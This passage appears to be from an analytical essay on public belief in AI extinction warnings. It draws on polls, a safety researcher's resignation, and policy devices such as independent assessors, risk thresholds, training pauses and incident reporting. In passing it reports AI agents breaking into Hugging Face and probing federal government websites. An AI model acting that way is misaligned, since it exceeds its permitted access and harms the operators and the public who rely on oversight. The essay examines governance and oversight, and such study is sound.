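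YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If people had tired of false alarms, concern should have fallen in both groups. Both had heard much the same warnings, so the gap probably has more to do with politics.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults a broader question in June 2026, about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited. That share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since.

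Repeated questions like these are valuable because, as Our World in Data notes, comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. Comparing different polls can be very misleading. Four recent ones asked about AI and human survival:

- In October 2025, a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.
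- Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, a poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported.
- On September 13–15, 2026, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
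- At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Most of the differences between these results probably come from the wording and from who answered. If they reflected real changes in belief, belief would have halved in the eight months between the first two and more than doubled in the roughly three months between the second and third. "Concerned" is an especially loose word, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still be very concerned about it.

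People can be very concerned about AI without treating it as urgent. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Jain's title says that they "don't care", which goes too far, since someone can worry about AI and still worry more about rent and wars. But the poll does show that a stated belief may have little effect on what people want their government to do first.

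None of these surveys can rule out a cry-wolf effect, because none had a comparison group of similar people who heard fewer warnings. AI also improved greatly over the period, which gave people new reasons to worry. Suppose better AI models alone would have raised concern among conservatives from 45% to 60%, but distrust of the companies lowered it by 16 points. YouGov would then have found the same 44% it did, despite a large cry-wolf effect.

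In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. They are the nearest thing to a comparison group, because they had probably heard more warnings than most. The cry-wolf effect would predict the opposite result, but this is weak evidence against it, because people who are already worried about AI may read more about it.

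### Trust in companies and government

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers every business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to trust in the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

Americans were more negative when Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in them, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none. This single poll can't show whether trust has fallen, and respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or power bills rather than false alarms.

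Confidence in government is also low and has barely changed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in Fox News polls, 39% of registered voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that voters did not trust either party to handle AI.

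The Politico poll asked more directly about motive. When AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity, about half of Americans think the leaders believe it, and another 26% think the warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. This is the best available measure of how many people suspect that AI companies use alarms for gain, but nobody seems to have asked the question in earlier years, so it is unclear whether the suspicion is growing or shrinking.

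Many people must distrust AI leaders in general but believe they are sincere about this danger. If the people in the Politico poll were as distrustful as those in Quinnipiac's two weeks later, at least 24% of Americans (50% + 74% − 100%) hold both views. Low trust in a company's leaders therefore does not reliably predict whether people will think its next warning is a trick.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes from the Politico poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The public does largely agree with AI leaders, but their warnings may not be the reason. In April 2023, eight weeks before Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement, 46% of Americans were already concerned about extinction. Six months after they signed it, 43% were.

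### Experiments with AI warnings

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else in the news, which polls can't do. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which describes three online experiments. A total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today, or as beneficial.

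In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it may still distract legislators, who have limited time. The results also show that such warnings still had some effect after years of publicity. But the experiments measured responses to a few headlines in one sitting, and a cry-wolf effect would take time to develop.

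A less rigorous test suggests that the evidence offered for a warning matters more than the speaker's fame. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts supporting AI safety rules to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

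For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says future dangers no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

The comparison suggests that people who ignore an executive's warning may listen when they hear about a real event. But it was not a randomised experiment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small.

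In the first round, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. People may therefore accept precautions because of other worries, such as jobs or their children's safety, even when they doubt that AI could kill everyone.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe the same AI warning more when it comes from an executive, an academic or a former employee. The events of September 2026 are a partial substitute, because a former employee, a current employee and several executives gave similar warnings within a few days.

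### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

Axios put the number of views at 142 million after about a day and a half. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's announcement in February 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic's safeguards team drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon was much less senior than Leike and had been at Anthropic for only about four months.

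People were still paying attention to warnings about AI when Coxon's appeared, seven years after OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Coxon's warning got more than 20 times as many views as Leike's, whereas a simple cry-wolf effect would make each warning less effective than the one before. View counts don't measure belief, though, and some readers will have come to mock the warning.

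Coxon also differed from the executives who had raised most of the earlier alarms, because he gave up a well-paid job while they kept their jobs, their shares and a say in the rules. By the earlier reasoning about costly signals, this should have made him more believable than Amodei or Altman. His reception is therefore decent evidence that distrust of AI companies had not spread to everyone who talks about extinction, but weaker evidence that people still believed the companies themselves.

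The reaction to Evan Hubinger supports this explanation. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw his post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

But giving up a job can't explain the difference between Coxon and earlier leavers, because Leike and Sharma gave up theirs too. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left, and by September most Americans opposed building them rapidly. News of the break-in at Hugging Face came out that summer. Other Anthropic researchers also backed Coxon publicly, which made it harder to dismiss him as one unhappy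 employee. His message was also starker than Leike's best-known complaint, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Luck may also have helped Coxon's post spread. Lichtenberg describes the availability cascade, a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, and a small accident of timing can start it. If Coxon's post spread this way, its reach is weak evidence of how credible people found him.

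There is no good before-and-after measure of how the post affected belief in extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. At the end of September 53% said more harm, little changed from March. But Coxon was warning about future systems, so someone could believe him completely without changing their answer about daily life.

### The response in Washington

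Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed a proposal for an AI kill switch. Lichtenberg rightly said that no earlier warning had drawn such a bipartisan response, but the Republican share was small. The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site, cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who called for regulation in response to Coxon, only three of them Republicans.

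On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). In the Politico poll, which was under way that day, 60% of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters.

Trump's tone then softened. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",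 according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

It is hard to tell how much Trump's beliefs had changed. A president might set up a task force because he had come to fear AI, because he saw it mainly as a source of national power, or because he was responding to polls before the November elections. Trump accepted some guardrails but opposed strong regulation, which suggests that he took the danger a little more seriously than in September, but not seriously enough to give up much to reduce it.

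Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law three months after Coxon's post, but that isn't strong evidence of disbelief, since Congress often takes years to pass a major law even when most members agree there is a problem.

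### Reasons people gave for disbelief

People who dismissed the September warnings usually said why, and their reasons differed. Trump said that talk of danger would help China, and he later made keeping up with China his condition for accepting guardrails. Competition with China is a better argument against slowing down than against believing the warnings. Under the cost-loss rule, falling behind China raises the cost of acting, so it takes a higher probability of catastrophe to justify acting. Falling behind doesn't make catastrophe any less likely.

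Few voters seem to share Trump's priority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would not restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

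In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans chose commercial motive as the reason, and it was also the main reason given in The Daily Wire's commentary. The site called the resignation "an op" to make Anthropic's product look powerful and to win regulation that would eliminate its competitors. It doubted how much Coxon had given up. His Anthropic shares reportedly would not vest, so he would never own them, but nobody knew what he still held in OpenAI. The site also noted that officers of three campaign groups had quickly shared his post, and that the groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

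Shared funding may help explain why campaigners promoted the post so quickly, but it doesn't show that Anthropic planned the resignation. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated it with anyone. The reaction shows that quitting a job won't convince everyone. The Daily Wire treated the support of Coxon's former colleagues as further evidence of a plot, although it made him more credible to others. But the Daily Wire also said that people should take the concerns seriously, whatever the reason for raising them.

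Past false alarms were the least common of these reasons. The clearest example is Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. Jones argues that executives have made so many failed predictions that nobody can tell whether a new "catastrophe" is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". But most of the failures he lists are promises rather than false alarms, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years. They are still a reason to doubt executives' forecasts. Jones also discusses the failed predictions together with the financial motive, so it isn't possible to tell from his essay which matters more. Like The Daily Wire, he thinks some of the danger is real, including AI-built biological weapons.

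No poll appears to have asked people who doubt AI warnings whether earlier false alarms are the reason. Without one, we can say only that suspicion of the motives behind AI warnings is common and that explicit complaints about past false alarms are harder to find.

Many informed sceptics doubt warnings about AI for reasons unrelated to who gives them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and seldom about what it can do now. For example, Yann LeCun argued that defences would keep pace with attacks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that a single failure could be final.

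Podcast guests may not say everything they think, and LeCun has elsewhere accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back its rivals. But people who doubt the forecast itself won't change their minds because a more trustworthy person repeats it. They need evidence about what AI systems do, which may be why the conservatives in the Engagious groups responded to the Hugging Face break-in after three famous executives had failed to convince them.

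## What makes a warning believable when the warner has an interest?

A warning from an interested party becomes more believable when someone else can check it, or when the warner would lose something by giving a false one. Governments, companies and researchers have tried or proposed at least five ways to create these conditions. All five have weaknesses, mostly because the warner still decides what outsiders can see. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of them makes people more likely to believe a warning about AI, so the evidence mainly covers how well each has worked in practice.

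### Independent assessors

One remedy is to let someone with less to gain decide whether to raise the alarm. Britain does this for terrorism. In 2003 the government set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, with staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and other departments, and the centre sets the national threat level without needing ministers' approval. In the American colour-coded system, a member of the president's cabinet made that decision.

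In May 2017, the day after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, the centre raised the level to "critical", the highest of five. Prime Minister Theresa May announced the change 16 days before a general election. The timing could have looked as suspicious as that of the American alert after the 2004 Democratic convention, but May could say that the decision was not hers. The centre lowered the level four days later, whereas the American alert lasted until after the election.

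Independence from ministers doesn't prevent mistakes. The centre lowered its threat level, then secret, weeks before bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. A parliamentary committee later called that decision reasonable on the intelligence available. The centre's head also reports to the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, so the centre is better protected against a politician's interest in an alarm than against an intelligence agency's.

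No comparable body sets an alert level for AI. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary arrangement between Anthropic and METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since AI that helps build better AI could advance faster than people can make it safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models.

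METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Their agreement still let them reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether their findings depended on it.

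A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that Anthropic had a case for keeping the material from the public but asking for a confidential copy by December 11. That would meet the company's stated objection, because legislators are not building a rival model.

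How much an assessor's agreement adds to a company's warning depends on whether the assessor would have contradicted the company if the warning were false. In the earlier worked example, belief in a danger rose from 9% to 63% when a second, honest warner independently agreed with a self-interested one. If there is a 20% chance that the second warner just repeats the first, belief rises only to 27%, and if the chance is 50%, it rises only to 15%.

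METR has contradicted Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

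Without METR's access, outsiders also would not have learned that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

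But Anthropic can choose its assessors. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Anthropic may also have welcomed METR's main finding, since it was preparing to sell shares and investors like rapid progress. An assessor's agreement would be more convincing if the company could not refuse access or withhold evidence from legislators.

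### Alerts that expire

An alert with an end date gives people an all-clear and forces the warner to justify any extension. It also gives the warner a record that others can check, which an alert that never ends does not. Suppose a government issues ten two-week alerts, each implying a 20% chance of an attack. If that figure is right, and guards don't deter anyone, the chance that all ten pass without an attack is about 11%. If the true risk was only 2% each time, the chance is about 82%. A listener who was 80% sure the government's figures were honest should be only about 34% sure after ten alerts without an attack.

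The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the American colour-coded alerts in April 2011, followed this principle. Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, promised that each alert would come with advice on what to do and would expire automatically unless new information justified extending it.

The department kept to the design and issued almost no alerts. It issued none before or after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. In December 2015 Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, began using bulletins, which had less demanding requirements, to describe general trends. The first bulletin acknowledged that officials knew of no specific and credible plot by a terrorist organisation.

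Bulletins had end dates, but officials often replaced one with another as it ran out, and a bulletin was in force for most of the next eight years. People therefore got no all-clear when a bulletin expired, much like airline passengers during the four-year orange alert. A bulletin issued in June 2025, after American air strikes on Iran, was closer to the original idea because it concerned a particular conflict and ran for three months, although it too named no specific plot.

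The bulletins may have helped police, and a persistent threat is a fair reason to renew a notice. But an expiry date makes a warning more credible only if renewal requires new evidence. Expiry dates also suit some AI dangers better than others. A company could issue a 60-day alert about a software flaw its model had found, but it could hardly put an end date on a warning about losing control of future AI.

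### Thresholds fixed in advance

Warners can give up some of their discretion by announcing beforehand what will make them raise the alarm. If a council has promised to close a mountain road whenever 30 centimetres of snow falls, drivers don't need to wonder why it closed the road on a particular day, because they can measure the snow themselves.

OpenAI has a rule of this kind for hacking ability. According to Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, the company must have safeguards in place during development if a model reaches the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two developments, the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet that threshold. The threshold therefore seems to have influenced what OpenAI did,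 although OpenAI also ran the tests.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is harder to check, because it is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

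There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because a company moving at twice the old pace makes what used to be a year's progress while it waits six months for firm measurements. Making the claim in the filing is also more serious than making it in a blog post, since investors can sue over misleading statements.

Outsiders can't measure an expectation, so Anthropic could perhaps have announced the same one in August or waited until spring. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to a statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By relying on expectations, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong, though that may not have been its reason.

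A threshold based only on observation would not have settled the matter either. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times on its main benchmark measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the threshold is a factor of two, a company could come out above or below it by choosing its method, so it would have to fix the method in advance as well as the number.

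Companies can also rewrite their rules. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons for an exception. He accepts that some rules should be loosened, but wants a much stronger justification for changing one just as it is about to apply.

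*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry to make such changes harder. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, because vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power. Repeated false alarms from a badly chosen trigger would also damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

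### Acts that cost the warner something

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that the industry may need to slow down, but actually slowing down would be more believable than saying so because they would have to give up more.

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, shows that the delay came at an awkward time. OpenAI had just lost $12.3 billion in a quarter on revenue of $6.7 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Its new safety monitoring also added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

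Customers barely noticed the pause, though. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11. Liu reports that some internet users suspected marketing, and that one wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has paused out of caution or because a training run failed.

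OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This pause may have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, because training uses the same scarce chips that serve customers. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026) had reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

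The public could not tell when the September pause began and ended. The AP dated the decision to September 25, hours after the disclosure. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would mean it had stopped around September 20. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI did not announce the resumption until October 23. For three weeks, anyone who took the pause as a sign of sincerity did not know that it had ended.

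The pause still had value as a precaution, since OpenAI used it to cut off internet access during training of its most advanced models. It would need independent verification to also serve as a signal. An assessor with access to computing records could confirm that a training run had stopped without revealing how the model worked.

Resignations are easier to check. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. The staff would make the sacrifice, so the call itself is weak evidence of Bengio's sincerity, though he has little obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

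| Act | Who bears the cost | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | The company and its investors | Very little without access to computing records |
| Resigning over safety | The employee | That the person left, but often not what they gave up |
| Urging others to resign | Those who follow the advice | Whether people leave, but not always why |

If many worried employees followed Bengio's advice, their departures would be a powerful warning. But each employee could give that warning only once, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. The companies would also lose the people most likely to notice a danger or speak frankly to an assessor. METR's work depended partly on interviews with staff who had stayed.

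### Graded responses and shared incident reports

People are more likely to act on a warning they only half believe if they can respond in a small way. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of responses for an AI company that finds a released model to be dangerous. The company could block certain users, limit how much anyone can use the model, disable some features, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down.

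In one scenario, a company raises its limit on hourly use, and criminals and political groups begin using the model to run agents that steal trade secrets and destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the restriction some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding safeguards.

A graded system of responses can still provide some protection when the warner has lost much of their credibility. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is higher than the precaution's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose distrust has reduced belief in a danger to 11%. The company should not shut down the model if doing so costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but a limit on use that costs 2% of the loss it would prevent is easily worthwhile.

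Each grade in this scheme is an action, unlike the colours of the American terror alerts. O'Brien and colleagues admit that companies may hesitate to take even the mild actions, because a restriction can damage their reputation, lose them sales or expose them to lawsuits. The scheme also fails for models that anyone can download, since the developer no longer controls access. The response may also come too late if an AI system does its damage within minutes.

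Shared incident reports would help people judge the next warning by giving them a record of what had gone wrong. People now depend heavily on companies to find and disclose their own failures. OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Yang. In September the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

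Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The agreement promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that it also promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Rivals and critics can hold the companies that signed to these promises, but the companies gave up very little by signing.

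The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could examine the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's public report, and their pay would not depend on the company's goodwill. According to Transformer, the draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

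Government evaluators would have an interest too. The Pentagon had already used a security label to pressure Anthropic, and a government with inspectors in every company and the power to block a model would have more leverage. Keeping evaluators out of contract negotiations and letting them publish their findings without a minister's approval would partly address this, as the example of Britain's terrorism centre suggests.

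### What a higher bar would cost

All these devices make it harder to raise an alarm, so some true warnings will come late or not at all. A company that waits for an assessor's approval may lose weeks. Penalties for false alarms would make this worse by giving honest advisers, who already keep quiet at times to protect their reputations, another reason to do so.

Suppose an engineer sees a sign of danger that has a probability p of being real. Let F be the penalty for raising a false alarm and M the penalty for keeping quiet about a real danger. If the engineer considers only these penalties, speaking up is worthwhile when

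p > F / (F + M)

If the two penalties are equal, the engineer will stay silent about any danger that is less than 50% likely. If a catastrophe justifies precautions even at a 2% probability, the penalty for silence would have to be 49 times the penalty for a false alarm to make the engineer report it at that point. A law that simply punished false alarms could therefore suppress the early, uncertain warnings that people most need.

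US aviation rules treat honest mistakes more leniently than deliberate violations. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others, and removed the names of the people who sent them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. A similar rule could protect an AI company that promptly reported a break-in by its own agents, or a researcher whose warning relied on a test later found to be faulty. It need not protect anyone who invented or hid evidence.

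Leverage is harder to define, because proving it seems to require knowing what the warner believed. A workable rule would forbid officials from offering to drop a warning in return for something that would not reduce the danger. A regulator could still withdraw a safety notice once a company had fixed the fault. But the Pentagon could not have accused Anthropic of being willing to sabotage its own software and then offered to drop the accusation if the company signed a contract, regardless of what Hegseth believed about the risk.
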